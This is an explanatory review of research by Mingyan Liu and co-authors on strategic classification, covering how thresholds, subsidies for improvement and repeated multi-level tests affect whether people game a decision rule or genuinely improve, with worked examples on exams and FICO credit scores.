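# Mingyan Liu's work on rewarding genuine improvement over gaming in strategic classification

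## Gaming, improvement and what a decision rule can do alone

Strategic classification, a field between machine learning and game theory, studies decisions about people who know the decision rule and can act on it beforehand. For example, a bank lends to applicants above a certain credit score, or a university admits applicants above a certain exam mark, and anyone who knows the cut-off can work towards it. Researchers call it improvement when a student studies and gains both skill and a better mark, and gaming when a student cheats and gains only the better mark. Gaming tends to take less effort, so a published rule can reward gaming instead of improvement.

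Mingyan Liu, a professor of electrical and computer engineering at the University of Michigan, studies how to make improvement a better choice than gaming. She chaired her department and later became an associate dean of the College of Engineering, according to the University of Michigan's *ece magazine 2023* (2023). She wrote the main 2022 paper with Kun Jin, also at Michigan; Xueru Zhang and Parinaz Naghizadeh of Ohio State University; and Mohammad Mahdi Khalili of Yahoo. Ziyuan Huang and Lina Alkarmi, both at Michigan, joined her for later work on repeated tests.

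### A game in two moves

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) describes the game from which much of the literature starts. Its opening example is a school that selects pupils by the number of books in their parents' home. That number correlates with success at school, but books are cheap, and parents who learn of the criterion can buy books that nobody will read. In the game, a player called Jury publishes a classifier, a rule that accepts or rejects applicants. Another player, Contestant, sees the rule and may then change his data at a cost. Economists call this a Stackelberg game, in which one side commits to a move and the other responds. Contestant changes his data only if the least costly change that would get him accepted costs less than acceptance is worth to him.

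Jury wants accurate decisions, and Hardt and colleagues measure accuracy against Contestant's original data. Because this measure excludes any improvement a rule brings about, a family that buys a hundred books and reads them counts the same as one that leaves them in boxes. The measure suited their aim of finding rules that hold up under manipulation, and they found an efficient way to learn such rules for a broad class of cost functions.

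Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Incentive Mechanisms for Strategic Classification and Regression Problems*, made that room by measuring accuracy against the agent's true quality after the response. "Agent" is their word for the person under judgement. In the exam case, the agent is a student with an attribute x, the real skill, which the decision maker cannot see. The student can add an amount a⁺ of improvement (studying) and an amount a⁻ of gaming (cheating), with these results:

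skill afterwards: x′ = x + a⁺

mark: z = x + a⁺ + a⁻

The mark is the feature, the observable measure used to make the decision. Studying costs a constant c⁺ per unit, and cheating a constant c⁻. A pass is worth 1. The decision maker publishes a threshold τ and passes everyone with z ≥ τ. Students with more skill are more likely to be qualified, and the decision maker wants to pass the qualified and fail the rest. The full model has many skills, marks and actions. A matrix P gives how much one unit of each action changes each mark, and the decision maker chooses weights w to combine the marks into one score.

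### What the student does

A student gains nothing from effort that leaves them short of the threshold τ, or from any effort beyond what they need to reach it. So the student either makes no effort or does just enough to reach τ exactly.

The student then chooses between studying and cheating by comparing how many marks each yields for the same cost. If cheating yields more, the student can replace any amount of studying with enough cheating to reach the same mark at a lower total cost. The student therefore puts all effort into the action with the highest return. In the full model, the return on action j is (Pᵀw)ⱼ/cⱼ, the points that a unit of the action adds to the score divided by the cost of that unit. Jin and colleagues assume that an indifferent student chooses improvement unless the decision maker recommends otherwise.

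The student acts only if closing the whole gap costs no more than the pass is worth. When cheating costs less than improving, this condition is (τ − x)c⁻ ≤ 1, so students within 1/c⁻ below the threshold act and those further down do nothing. Jin and colleagues call this 1/c⁻ band the manipulation margin.

In their simulations, they set the cost of improvement at 8 and the cost of gaming at 4, with equal effect on the score. If marks run from 0 to 1 and the threshold is 0.7, the margin is 1/4 wide, from 0.45 to 0.7. A student with skill 0.6 could close the gap by studying at a cost of 0.8. That is less than the pass is worth, so the student would study if there were no other way, but cheating costs only 0.4. For a student with skill 0.5, studying would cost 1.6, which is more than the pass is worth, but cheating at 0.8 is still worthwhile. Nobody studies, because cheating closes the same gap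 at half the cost.

According to Jin and colleagues, this difference in cost gives rise to Goodhart's law, which they quote as "once a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Before the threshold was public, a student with a mark of 0.7 had a skill of 0.7. Now a student with that mark may have any skill between 0.45 and 0.7, and the decision maker cannot tell which.

A decision maker can repair part of the damage by raising the threshold. To pass students with a skill of at least 0.7, they can announce a threshold of 0.95. Students with a skill of 0.7 or more then cheat to reach 0.95, and those below 0.7 give up. Jin and colleagues use this equivalence in one of their proofs. The right students pass, provided the decision maker knows how much effort cheating takes. But nobody has learned anything, and a student with a skill of exactly 0.7, who deserved to pass, has had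 to put in so much effort that it cancels out the benefit of passing.

### When no rule can make studying pay

Moving the threshold shifts the band of cheats along the scale and leaves the relative price of studying where it was. Theorem 3.3 of the 2022 paper extends the point to any number of marks and any choice of weights. It relies on a quantity called substitutability. For an action i, this is the cost of the cheapest mix of actions that raises every feature at least as much as one unit of i does, divided by the cost of i:

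κᵢ = min cᵀa / cᵢ, over all a ≥ 0 with Pa ≥ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the column of P for action i. The value never exceeds 1, because an action can always substitute for itself. If it equals 1, the action has no cheaper substitute, and a polynomial-time algorithm can find weights that make the action worth taking. If it is below 1 for every improvement action, no rule can induce improvement, because whatever the weights, the agent can replace honest effort with a mix of gaming actions that gives the same score at lower cost.

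In the exam case, one unit of cheating at 4 replaces one unit of studying at 8, so the substitutability of studying is 4/8 = 0.5. Whatever the threshold, the student can raise the mark by the same amount through cheating for half of what studying takes.

The result depends on constant unit costs. Jin and colleagues remark that their findings carry over to other cost functions, but their appendix contains an important exception. Suppose the cost of effort is √(a₁² + a₂²), where a₁ is studying and a₂ is cheating. For someone who is already cheating, the first bit of studying then adds almost nothing to the cost, so the best response is a mixture. If the two are equally effective at raising the mark, the student closes half the gap by each, and the rule alone induces what Jin and colleagues call partial improvement. It seems plausible that a student finds the first hour of revision easier than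 the tenth. If so, the claim that no rule can induce improvement is too strong, and it is safer to conclude that no rule will eliminate the cheating.

### Two measures instead of one

A decision maker who can measure more than one thing has more options. *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2018), from which Jin and colleagues took the idea of substitutability, gives the example of a teacher who grades students on a test and on homework. A unit of effort spent studying has an effect of 2 on each. The same unit has an effect of 3 on the test if the student cheats there, or 3 on the homework if the student copies the answers, so dishonesty has a larger effect than studying on either piece of work alone.

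To match one unit of studying on both pieces, however, the student needs two thirds of a unit of cheating and two thirds of a unit of copying, or 4/3 in all. No substitute for studying takes less effort, so its substitutability is 1. If scores rise in proportion to effort and the two pieces count equally, a unit of studying adds 2 points to the final grade, while a unit of cheating or copying adds 1.5. Studying adds the most for any weight on the test between one third and two thirds. If the test counts for 80 per cent, the scheme fails because a unit of cheating on it adds 2.4 points, more than a unit of studying.

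Adjusting the weights works only up to a point. If cheating and copying had an effect of 5 instead of 3, the student could replace a unit of studying with 0.8 units of dishonest effort, and no weighting would help. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that when substitutability is below 1, every monotone rule (one under which better marks never hurt) fails. They also prove that wherever some monotone rule works, a weighted sum works too.

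This is consistent with Theorem 3.3, which draws the same distinction. The teacher succeeds because one kind of effort raises two marks. Kleinberg and Raghavan's other example is a restaurant on a review site. The owner can buy good reviews or pay people to check in, but better food raises both ratings and visits. Adding measures does not help when honest work improves only one of them. Jin and colleagues give the example of exams in several subjects, each with its own way of studying and its own, easier way of cheating. With constant unit costs, adding a fifth subject does not change the student's inclination to cheat.

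### A higher threshold

*Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (Alhanouti and Naghizadeh, 2025) concludes that a firm that anticipates gaming sets a higher threshold and can thereby get more improvement. The model has one score and one threshold, and gaming takes less effort than improvement. The conclusion appears to contradict Theorem 3.3 directly, although Naghizadeh co-authored both papers.

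Agents in the model can improve, game or do nothing. Each action has a fixed cost, and the rise in score that follows is random. Improvement costs more than gaming and is more likely to produce a rise of any given size. The model also generously assumes that improvement always makes an unqualified agent qualified. Agents weigh the cost of an action against how much it raises their chance of acceptance.

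In their simulations, which use data on FICO credit scores, gaming costs 0.2 and adds between 0.07 and 0.45 to a score on a scale from 0 to 1. Improvement costs 0.3 and adds between 0.45 and 0.85 for an unqualified agent. Someone 0.05 short of the threshold would succeed either way, and so games because it costs less. Someone 0.5 short has no chance by gaming but a good chance by improving. It follows from these figures that unqualified agents game when they are within about 0.1 of the threshold and improve when they are between about 0.1 and 0.7 short of it. If the firm raises the threshold, people who were just below it and would have gamed are now far enough away that improving is the better choice.

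Alhanouti and Naghizadeh prove, under several conditions on scores and costs, that the anticipating firm sets a higher threshold than a firm that takes scores at face value. Unqualified agents then gain less from gaming, and both qualified and unqualified agents improve more. Qualified agents also game more, because some who would have passed on their own score no longer do. But if the cost of improvement is high enough, every agent who acts at all will game, wherever the threshold lies.

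The simulations, with 50 runs of 1,000 agents at each setting, mostly support this. Unqualified agents improved more under the anticipating firm, especially in groups with few qualified members at the start. In those groups, however, the anticipating firm set a lower threshold than the other firm, so anticipating gaming does not always mean setting a higher threshold. The simulated effects of effort are also large. Alhanouti and Naghizadeh base them on published estimates that improvement adds 45 to 85 points to a credit score, but FICO scores run from 300 to 850, so 85 points is about 15 per cent of the range, not 85 per cent.

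The two papers are compatible because they make different assumptions about what gaming can achieve, and part of the difference is how its cost compares with that of improvement. At costs of 8 and 4, a point on the exam costs twice as much by studying as by cheating. In the credit simulations, improvement costs more per action but less per point. An unqualified agent gets an average rise of 0.65 from improving at a cost of 0.3, and 0.26 from gaming at a cost of 0.2. At those costs per point, agents in the model of Jin and colleagues would also improve.

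How far gaming can move an agent probably matters more than the randomness of each action's effect, since much the same pattern would appear if those effects were fixed. Jin and colleagues let an agent game as much as the gap requires, at a constant cost per unit, so distance from the threshold affects whether an agent acts but not which action it chooses. Alhanouti and Naghizadeh allow a single act of gaming with a limited effect. That limit alone would make the choice of action depend on distance, because an agent 0.5 below the threshold could not reach it by gaming, even if gaming cost almost nothing.

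Which model fits depends on the test. A student with the answer key can reach any mark, so raising the threshold doesn't prevent cheating. Renting a place on someone else's credit account, one of the tactics behind the credit simulations, raises a score only so far, so a higher threshold may well push people towards paying their bills on time. In *Multi-Level Strategic Classification*, Huang, Alkarmi and Liu (2026) still treat the answer-key case as the basic problem. They hold that when gaming is easier than improving, a decision rule can't bring about improvement in a single encounter without an outside instrument such as a subsidy. Jin and colleagues chose a subsidy that discounts the cost of studying.

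## Subsidising improvement

Jin and colleagues propose that the decision maker announce the rule for passing together with a discount on the cost of improvement. For example, a university could publish its pass mark along with an offer of cheap tutoring. Students would then know about both before choosing between studying and cheating.

The decision maker in this model cares only about accurate decisions, not about students' skill in itself. But a student who reaches the threshold by studying is more likely to be qualified than one who cheats, so passing that student is more likely to be correct. The decision maker subsidises studying when this gain in accuracy is worth more than the discount costs.

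The discount lowers the cost of each unit of improvement by Δc, up to a cap on each student's total discount. The cap matters because some students need so much tutoring that subsidising it would cost more than the gain in accuracy is worth.

### The smallest discount that works

Since students choose the action with the highest return, a discount on an improvement action j has to raise the return on j at least to the return on the best gaming action i:

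(Pᵀw)ⱼ / (cⱼ − Δcⱼ) ≥ (Pᵀw)ᵢ / cᵢ

Rearranging this gives the minimum effective discount, which is Lemma 3.4 of the 2022 paper:

Δcⱼ* = cⱼ − cᵢ · (Pᵀw)ⱼ / (Pᵀw)ᵢ

If studying and cheating raise the mark equally, the discount is the difference between their costs. When studying costs 8 per unit and cheating costs 4, the discount is 4 per unit. For the student with a skill of 0.6 who needs a mark of 0.7, it cuts the cost of studying from 0.8 to 0.4, the same as the cost of cheating. If a unit of studying raised the mark only half as much as a unit of cheating, the discount would have to be 6.

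The decision maker could also penalise cheating. *To Give or Not to Give?* (2025) describes penalties and subsidies as two ways to make improvement more attractive relative to manipulation, since penalties raise the cost of manipulation and subsidies lower the cost of genuine change. An expected penalty of 4 per unit would also make the exam student indifferent, but the student would bear the cost and the university would have to catch cheats. Huang and colleagues mention another outside instrument, collaboration, which Jin, Huang and Liu proposed in 2023.

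Jin and colleagues require a subsidy to meet two standard conditions from economics. Individual rationality means that nobody is worse off for taking part. Incentive compatibility means that agents do what the designer expects because it is in their own interest. The minimum discount only just meets both conditions. The student spends as much to pass as before, and the decision maker keeps the whole measured gain. Students in the model place no value on skill for its own sake, so the model probably understates what they get out of studying.

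### Paying for high marks instead

A bonus for high marks would be easier to administer, because the decision maker would not need to know how a student earned them. Jin and colleagues consider this in an appendix and conclude that finding the best bonus is computationally intractable. The bonus can differ at every mark, and a change at one mark may alter the behaviour of every student who starts below it. To compare two schemes, the decision maker has to work out how each student would respond. That problem is generally non-convex, so a search that keeps making small improvements may stop at a local optimum that is not the student's best response. Simpler schemes would make responses easy to predict, but the best scheme may not be among them.

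Jin and colleagues show that it doesn't help to ask students to report their initial skill so that the bonus rewards only progress. Either the students have a reason to lie, or a bonus based on marks alone would do just as well.

Another, simpler objection to the bonus in the exam case is that any student with a mark of 0.9 can collect it, and cheating is still the easiest way to get that mark. The bonus may persuade students to make more effort, but they will put all of it into cheating. A discount on tutoring avoids this because it makes studying more attractive relative to cheating. However, the university has to be able to tell what it is paying for. It can check that a student attended the tutorials, but it can't as easily check that the student tried to learn.

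### Which students are worth subsidising

The subsidy surplus is the decision maker's gain in accuracy minus the cost of the discount. Let l(x) be the likelihood function, the chance that a student with skill x is qualified. A student who cheats up to the threshold τ passes with a chance l(x) of being qualified, while one who studies up to it passes with a chance l(τ). When studying and cheating have equal effects on the mark, the surplus from a student who would otherwise have cheated is:

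s(x) = l(τ) − l(x) − (τ − x)Δc

The total surplus is the average over all students, including those who never claim the discount.

The numbers in this example are invented, not taken from the 2022 paper. Suppose that studying costs 3.5 per unit, cheating costs 2 per unit, a pass is worth 1 and the threshold is 0.5. Up to the threshold, a student with skill x has a 2x² chance of being qualified, which rises from 0 at no skill to 0.5 at the threshold. Cheating from 0 to 0.5 costs 1, the value of a pass, so without a subsidy every student below the threshold cheats and passes. The minimum effective discount on studying is 3.5 − 2 = 1.5 per unit.

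| Student's skill | Cost of the discount | Gain in accuracy | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.48 | −0.12 |
| 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0 |
| 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.03 |
| 0.45 | 0.075 | 0.095 | 0.02 |

The subsidy is worthwhile to the decision maker only for students between 0.25 and 0.5. For a student at a distance d below the threshold, the gain in accuracy is 2d − 2d², or 2 − 2d for each unit of studying. A unit costs the decision maker 1.5, so the gain exceeds the cost only when the student is less than 0.25 away. A cap of 0.375 covers exactly that distance. Students further below the threshold get no help, even though they would gain the most skill.

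This cut-off depends on how much the decision maker values accuracy. In the model, a correct decision is worth 1 to the decision maker, just as a pass is worth 1 to the student. But a bank need not value a correct decision exactly as much as an applicant values a loan. If a correct decision were worth 1.5, the decision maker would gain from subsidising any student with a skill above 0.

### Finding the best subsidy

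In the example, the decision maker only has to choose where to set the cap. In general, it also has to choose which kind of improvement to subsidise and whether to offer more than the minimum discount. A larger discount can reach students who are too far below the threshold to act otherwise. Jin and colleagues give a case in which 80 per cent of agents are this far below, each with a 0.49 chance of being qualified. The minimum discount has no effect on them, because reaching the threshold still costs more than a pass is worth. A slightly larger discount gets all of them to study enough to reach the threshold, where their chance of being qualified is 0.7. Rejecting them was correct with probability 0.51 and passing them is now correct with probability 0.7, so accuracy rises by 0.19 for each of them and by 0.152 overall.

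Jumps like this make the problem non-convex. Theorem 3.5 states that finding the best subsidy is therefore NP-hard, which would mean that no known algorithm can solve every case in a reasonable time as the problem grows. The proof supports only the weaker claim that the problem is non-convex. Many non-convex problems are easy to solve, and the appendix does not derive the result from a problem already known to be hard. Jin and colleagues also describe a grid search, which tries many discounts at small intervals. When the weights in the rule match the true importance of each attribute, the search comes close to the best subsidy unless too many agents have similar scores. For a test with a single mark, the difficulty may not matter much in practice.

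The problem becomes much easier if the likelihood function is convex up to the threshold, so that each further unit of skill raises the chance of being qualified by more than the last. Studying is then worth the most near the threshold, while the discount on each unit stays the same. If subsidising one student is worthwhile, so is subsidising everyone closer to the threshold, and the decision maker only has to find the cut-off. Under this condition, Theorem 3.6 gives a polynomial-time algorithm whose subsidies never lose money, though it may miss the best subsidy or find none at all. Theorem 3.7 gives a faster method for cases where gaming is cheaper and the weights match the true importance of each attribute. It finds the best subsidy if the student at the far edge of the manipulation margin is not worth subsidising.

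### Relying on indifferent students

At the minimum discount, students are indifferent between studying and cheating, so the scheme depends heavily on the assumption that indifferent students follow the decision maker's recommendation.

In the example, the student with a skill of 0.1 needs 0.4 more to pass. The cap of 0.375 covers the discount on 0.25 units of studying. The student could study for those 0.25 units and cheat for the other 0.15, at the same total cost as cheating for all 0.4. This would raise the chance of being qualified from 0.02 to 0.245, a gain of 0.225, but the decision maker would pay 0.375 for it. To avoid this loss, the decision maker has to recommend that the student only cheat, which a university is unlikely to do, and the student has to comply.

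If skill is spread evenly between 0 and 1, subsidising the students between 0.25 and 0.5 yields a surplus of about 0.005 per student across the whole class. If everyone below 0.25 also claims the full discount, the loss on them is about 0.031, six times as much. Raising the discount slightly, so that nobody is indifferent, makes this worse. The stronger students would then definitely study, but the weaker ones would definitely claim as much as they could and cheat for the rest. The decision maker needs a way to turn away students who will not reach the threshold honestly, but cannot see who they are.

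### When the decision is a number

In the regression version of the model, the decision maker predicts an agent's quality as a number, which the agent wants to be as high as possible. A bank might set credit limits this way. With no threshold to reach, an agent who benefits from effort on balance would keep increasing it without limit. Jin and colleagues therefore give every agent the same budget B. Since an extra point is worth the same to everyone, all agents make the same choice, whatever their starting quality.

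If gaming is cheaper, every agent spends the whole budget on it and inflates the prediction by the same amount g. The decision maker's error is then g², apart from random noise. Suppose that a subsidy replaces a share α of the inflation with real improvement, and that replacing all of it would cost K. The error falls to (1 − α)²g² and the subsidy costs αK. The total is lowest at:

α* = 1 − K / (2g²)

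The best share of gaming to replace with improvement is below 1 whenever the subsidy costs anything, so the best subsidy leaves some gaming in place (Theorem 4.4). For example, suppose gaming costs 0.5 per unit, improvement costs 1 per unit and each agent has a budget of 0.5. Each agent then inflates the prediction by 1, and replacing all of this gaming with improvement would cost 0.5 in subsidy. The best subsidy replaces three quarters of it, because replacing the last quarter would reduce the squared error by only 0.0625 and cost another 0.125.

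However, Jin and colleagues exclude a cheaper option by restricting the prediction to a weighted sum of the features, with no constant term. Every agent inflates the prediction by the same g, so a decision maker who could subtract g from every prediction would remove the error without paying a subsidy. Nobody would improve, but a selfish decision maker would not mind. Similarly, their Lemma 4.3 shows that if the weights are accurate and agents do nothing or already improve, the best subsidy is zero, because the predictions are as good as they can be.

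### Results on credit scores

Jin and colleagues tested the pass-or-fail version on FICO credit scores from a 2007 report by the US Federal Reserve. For the single-group experiment, they used only white borrowers' scores. They treated each person's score, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, as their true quality, and took the chance of being qualified from actual repayment rates. They assumed costs of 8 for improvement and 4 for gaming. They also assumed how borrowers would respond, since no real borrower received a subsidy.

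Across the thresholds Jin and colleagues tried, the decision maker was never worse off with the subsidy than without it. This must be so, since a rational decision maker can always choose to offer nothing. As the threshold changed, the improvement in borrowers' quality and the subsidy surplus rose and fell together, with a correlation of 0.92. Jin and colleagues take this as a sign that a selfish decision maker's subsidy also serves the public. The correlation is encouraging, but part of it is built in, because for anyone who would have passed by gaming, the surplus is the improvement minus the cost of the discount.

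They also found that the benefit shrinks as the gap between the two costs widens. At costs of 8 and 4, the discount is 4 per unit, so the chance of repayment has to rise by an average of more than 4 percentage points for each hundredth of the scale a borrower covers, which is possible only where the repayment curve is steep.

Another problem is that the curve is S-shaped and roughly convex only up to a score of 0.3, where the chance of repayment reaches one half. Jin and colleagues say that the curve satisfies their convexity condition, which is true for thresholds up to 0.3. But with a manipulation margin of 0.25, a decision maker who set the threshold at 0.3 would accept everyone above 0.05. Without a subsidy, the most accurate threshold would be about 0.55, so that only people above 0.3 could game their way in. The curve is not convex at 0.55, so the guarantees in Theorems 3.6 and 3.7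 do not apply. Where the curve flattens, the people furthest from the threshold bring the greatest return on the subsidy, and Jin and colleagues have to use a grid search instead.

### When the subsidy changes the threshold

The promise that nobody will be worse off holds only if the decision rule stays the same. In the credit simulation, adding a subsidy changes the best threshold, so a decision maker who introduces a subsidy has a reason to move the threshold too.

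Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan (2018), in *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation*, show that subsidies can turn out badly for the people being classified. In their model all effort is gaming, so every subsidy pays for gaming. Gaming costs more for one of two groups, so a single threshold either lets in some unqualified members of the group with lower costs or keeps out some qualified members of the other. Subsidising the group with higher costs makes the groups more alike, which lets the decision maker classify them more accurately.

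In their main example, the decision maker sets a threshold of 0.398 without a subsidy and judges everyone in the disadvantaged group correctly. With the subsidy, members of that group pay only 55.8 per cent of their costs, but the threshold rises to 0.546 and some qualified members no longer pass. Those who still do pay more. Under the example's cost function, someone with an initial score of 0.35 pays 0.99 instead of 0.47. The other group has to reach the higher threshold without help. Only the decision maker is better off with the subsidy.

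The example shows that subsidising gaming can be worthwhile for the decision maker when groups have different costs, although Jin and colleagues cite this work as showing that it never is. The main difference between the models is that in Jin and colleagues' model, a discount on improvement makes people more skilled. Hu and colleagues rule this out by assumption, although they acknowledge that effort to meet a criterion sometimes improves real quality. But the risk of a higher threshold is the same in both models. Hu and colleagues suggest that a conscientious decision maker can avoid the harm by classifying people as it would have without the subsidy. A selfish one would have to give up some accuracy to do so.

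## Rewarding improvement through repeated tests

A subsidy lowers the cost of studying at the decision maker's expense. Huang and colleagues argue that repeated tests can also encourage studying, because improvement lasts while gaming must be repeated for each test. Suppose, with the exam costs of 8 for studying and 4 for cheating, that a student needs one more unit of skill to pass and a fifth of any skill gained fades before the next exam. Over three exams, studying costs 11.2 in total (8 at first, then 1.6 before each of the next two exams to make up for what has faded), compared with 12 for cheating every time.

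### Levels, promotion and relegation

In the multi-level model, an agent starts on the lowest of several levels and takes a test in every period. If the agent's feature reaches the threshold of the next level, the agent moves up one level. If it falls short of the current level's threshold, the agent moves down one. Otherwise, the agent stays at the same level. The lowest level gives no reward, and each level above it gives r more per period than the one below.

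As before, improvement costs c⁺ per unit and gaming costs a smaller c⁻. Between tests, the attribute changes as follows:

next attribute = γ × (attribute + improvement) + δ × (level reached − 1)

The retention factor γ, between 0 and 1, is the share of the attribute that an agent keeps. The leg-up δ is a boost that grows with the level. Huang and colleagues give the example of a student whose teacher calls on them more often after a good mark, so they learn more. Agents also have a discount factor β, which measures how much they care about the future. At β = 0.8, a reward in the next period is worth 80 per cent of the same reward now.

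The decision maker looks for the shortest series of thresholds under which the agent never games, reaches the top level, and keeps its attribute at or above a target M.

### The cost of improvement when it lasts

Suppose an agent replaces one unit of improvement with one unit of gaming. The feature is the same, so the test result is the same. In the next period the agent's attribute is lower by γ, and the agent can make this up by improving then. That costs γc⁺, which counts as βγc⁺ today. The switch saves c⁺ and costs c⁻ + βγc⁺, so it pays whenever:

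(1 − βγ)c⁺ > c⁻

The same argument applies in the next period, so the agent puts off improvement forever. This result, Proposition 2.1, holds for any number of levels and any thresholds. The left-hand side is the effective cost of improvement, which is the cost of today's effort minus what that effort saves tomorrow.

When both factors are 0.8, the effective cost is 36 per cent of the stated cost (1 − 0.8 × 0.8). Studying, with a stated cost of 8 per unit, then has an effective cost of 2.88. This is less than the cost of cheating, which is 4, so the university may not need the discount of 4 per unit that a single exam would require. But if students forget half of what they learn between exams, the effective cost of studying is 4.8 and no series of exams will make them study. An agent who does not care about the future has a β of 0 and faces the full cost, as in the one-shot game.

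### Behaviour at a single threshold

Even when the effective cost is low enough, the result depends on the threshold. Suppose the improvement cost is 0.8, the gaming cost is 0.7, both factors are 0.8, the reward for holding the upper of two levels is 1, and there is no leg-up. According to the formulas of Huang and colleagues, nobody games if the threshold is below about 6.0. If it is no higher than about 3.5, even an agent with an attribute of zero improves enough to pass. At a threshold of 5, agents with an attribute of at least 2.75 improve and the rest do nothing. Those who pass lose one unit of attribute before each new test, and replacing it costs 0.8, which leaves them 0.2 of the reward.

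When the threshold is above 6.25, this upkeep costs more than the reward, so no agent stays honest for long. Some agents still improve at first. At a threshold of 6.5, an agent with an attribute of 6.4 improves by 0.1, partly because this leaves less to fake next time. By the next period the attribute has fallen to 5.2, and the agent games the remaining 1.3 at a cost of 0.91. After that the gap is too wide for gaming to be worthwhile, so the agent gives up and the attribute falls towards zero. Agents further from the threshold game from the start. This reverses the pattern in Alhanouti and Naghizadeh's credit model, where people just below the threshold game and those further away improve. When the threshold is above about 7.1, every agent who acts games.

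A threshold can also be too low if there is a leg-up. With a leg-up of 0.8 and a retention factor of 0.8, the attribute of an agent who holds the second level moves towards 4 without any effort. If the threshold is 3, the agent can game until the leg-up raises their attribute above 3, and then stop. Huang and colleagues prove that under some conditions on reward and cost, agents facing such a low threshold either only game or combine gaming with a little improvement.

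### The ceiling without a leg-up

Upkeep also limits how far a longer series of levels can take an agent. To hold an attribute of μ at the top level, an agent without a leg-up has to replace (1 − γ)μ in every period. Suppose that the agent lets the attribute slip to γμ and holds it there instead. Upkeep falls by (1 − γ)²μ per period, which saves c⁺(1 − γ)²μ / (1 − β) over time. At worst, the agent drops one level per period and loses r, then 2r, then 3r, which adds up to r / (1 − β)² after discounting. Slipping is therefore the better choice whenever:

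μ > r / ((1 − β)(1 − γ)²c⁺)

Theorem 4.1 states that no design can meet a target at or above this value. With a reward of 1.8, an improvement cost of 0.8, and discount and retention factors of 0.8, the ceiling is about 281. Raising the discount factor to 0.9 doubles the ceiling, while raising the retention factor to 0.9 quadruples it. The ceiling therefore depends more on how well agents retain what they learn than on how patient they are.

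The theorem doesn't guarantee that agents can get close to the ceiling, but they can improve a lot without a leg-up. In one numerical test with a retention factor of 0.9, five levels were enough for agents to honestly reach an attribute of about 22.

### Thresholds that need no upkeep

With a leg-up, the decision maker can choose thresholds at which upkeep is zero. At level l, the attribute stays constant without effort if the leg-up exactly replaces what fades:

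(1 − γ)x = δ(l − 1), so x = δ(l − 1) / (1 − γ)

Theorem 4.2 sets the thresholds at these values, which are δ / (1 − γ) apart. Lower thresholds would let agents game their way up and rely on the leg-up for the rest, while higher ones would require agents to keep spending effort on upkeep.

Each promotion then requires a single improvement of δ / (1 − γ), and the agent receives an extra r in every period from then on. The extra reward is worth r / (1 − β), so the climb pays if:

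r ≥ c⁺δ(1 − β) / (1 − γ)

If the reward is lower than this, no series of thresholds works for any target. If the reward is high enough and gaming costs enough relative to improvement, this series works for every target. The condition on gaming is stricter than in Proposition 2.1. With both factors at 0.8, gaming must cost at least 47.5 per cent as much as improvement, compared with the 36 per cent needed for any improvement. The exam costs of 8 and 4 satisfy both conditions.

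This is the basis for the paper's main claim, that agents can reach arbitrarily high levels by honest effort alone. The claim is correct within the model, but the climb can be extremely slow. In their simulations, Huang and colleagues use a leg-up of 0.01 and a retention factor of 0.8, which puts the thresholds 0.05 apart. An agent can climb only one level per test, so reaching an attribute of 10 takes about 200 tests at best. With a leg-up of 0.8, the thresholds would be 4 apart and the agent would need only three promotions.

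The claim also requires the leg-up to grow without limit. An agent with an attribute of 10 loses 2 units per period, and the leg-up at the top of the 200 levels replaces the whole loss. A teacher's attention seems unlikely to grow like that. In an appendix, Huang and colleagues consider leg-ups that grow more slowly. If the leg-up has a maximum, the guarantee covers targets only up to that maximum divided by (1 − γ). If it grows with the square root or the logarithm of the level, the guarantee still covers every target, but the thresholds get increasingly close together. With the same figures, a target of 10 would take 40,000 levels with the square root and roughly 10⁸⁷ with the logarithm.

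### Four simulated cases

The simulations need at most eight levels, because the decision maker has a different aim and can give much larger rewards. Huang and colleagues let the decision maker trade off accuracy, the agents' attributes and the cost of rewards, rather than requiring perfect honesty and a fixed target. The decision maker chooses the reward as well as the thresholds. Huang and colleagues take the agents' starting attributes from FICO credit scores, rescaled to 0 to 10, and assume everything else about the agents. Both factors are 0.8 and the leg-up is 0.01.

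| Case | Improvement cost | Effective cost | Gaming cost | Levels | Reward per level | Top threshold | Decision maker's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0.8 | 0.288 | 0.7 | 6 | 1.80 | 10.76 | 630.4 |
| II | 1.5 | 0.54 | 1.2 | 7 | 2.51 | 11.92 | 629.9 |
| III | 0.8 | 0.288 | 0.4 | 2 | 4.48 | 11.98 | 628.8 |
| IV | 1.5 | 0.54 | 0.4 | 8 | 0.63 | 7.98 | 107.9 |

In the first three cases, improvement effectively costs less than gaming, and the agent that Huang and colleagues trace from zero improves steadily up to the top level. In Case IV, where improvement effectively costs more, the agent games, gets stuck at the fifth of eight levels and never improves.

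The minimum reward in Theorem 4.2 is only 0.008, and the reward in Case I is 225 times that. Agents are therefore willing to take much bigger steps and to bear the cost of upkeep. At the top threshold of 10.76, they lose about 2.15 units per period. The leg-up replaces 0.05 of this, and agents replace the rest themselves at a cost of about 1.7, for a reward of 9. The decision maker can easily bear the cost of these rewards, because each unit of attribute counts for 5 in its utility, while six levels at this reward cost it about 0.11 per period. The simulations therefore support the argument that improvement is worthwhile because it lasts, but they provide little evidence about the leg-up, which has little effect here.

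Case III has only two levels, so agents take a single test repeatedly. It does almost as well as Case I, which suggests that repetition matters more than the number of levels. The small differences between the first three cases may not mean much, because the search for the best design was short, with at most 30 rounds of 10 candidates for each number of levels.

### Reaching the top by gaming

In another run, gaming costs slightly less than Theorem 4.2 requires. Improvement costs 1 and gaming costs 0.365, just above the 0.36 at which improvement becomes possible. The leg-up is 0.8, and the five thresholds are set at 0, 4, 8, 12 and 16, following the theorem.

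The agent games through four tests in a row and reaches the top level. In the model, its attribute is then about 6.6, although the level requires 16. It can't hold the position, so it drops a level by doing nothing, games its way back and repeats this until the leg-up has raised its attribute to about 11.3. It then chooses to improve for the first and only time, by about 4.7, and stays at the top honestly. The decision maker ends up with a qualified agent but has rewarded an unqualified one for several periods, which would not be worthwhile if the top level were a surgeon's post.

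Honesty was also fragile in runs with costs of 1 and 0.5. With a retention factor of 0.9, agents never gamed. At 0.7 and 0.8, they started mostly honest, but improvement later settled at 10 to 40 per cent of their effort. At 0.4 and 0.5, Huang and colleagues report that agents alternated between pure improvement and pure gaming. This conflicts with Proposition 2.1, which rules out any improvement at those values. The plots may count periods without effort as improvement, which would explain the conflict.

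### Declining to decide

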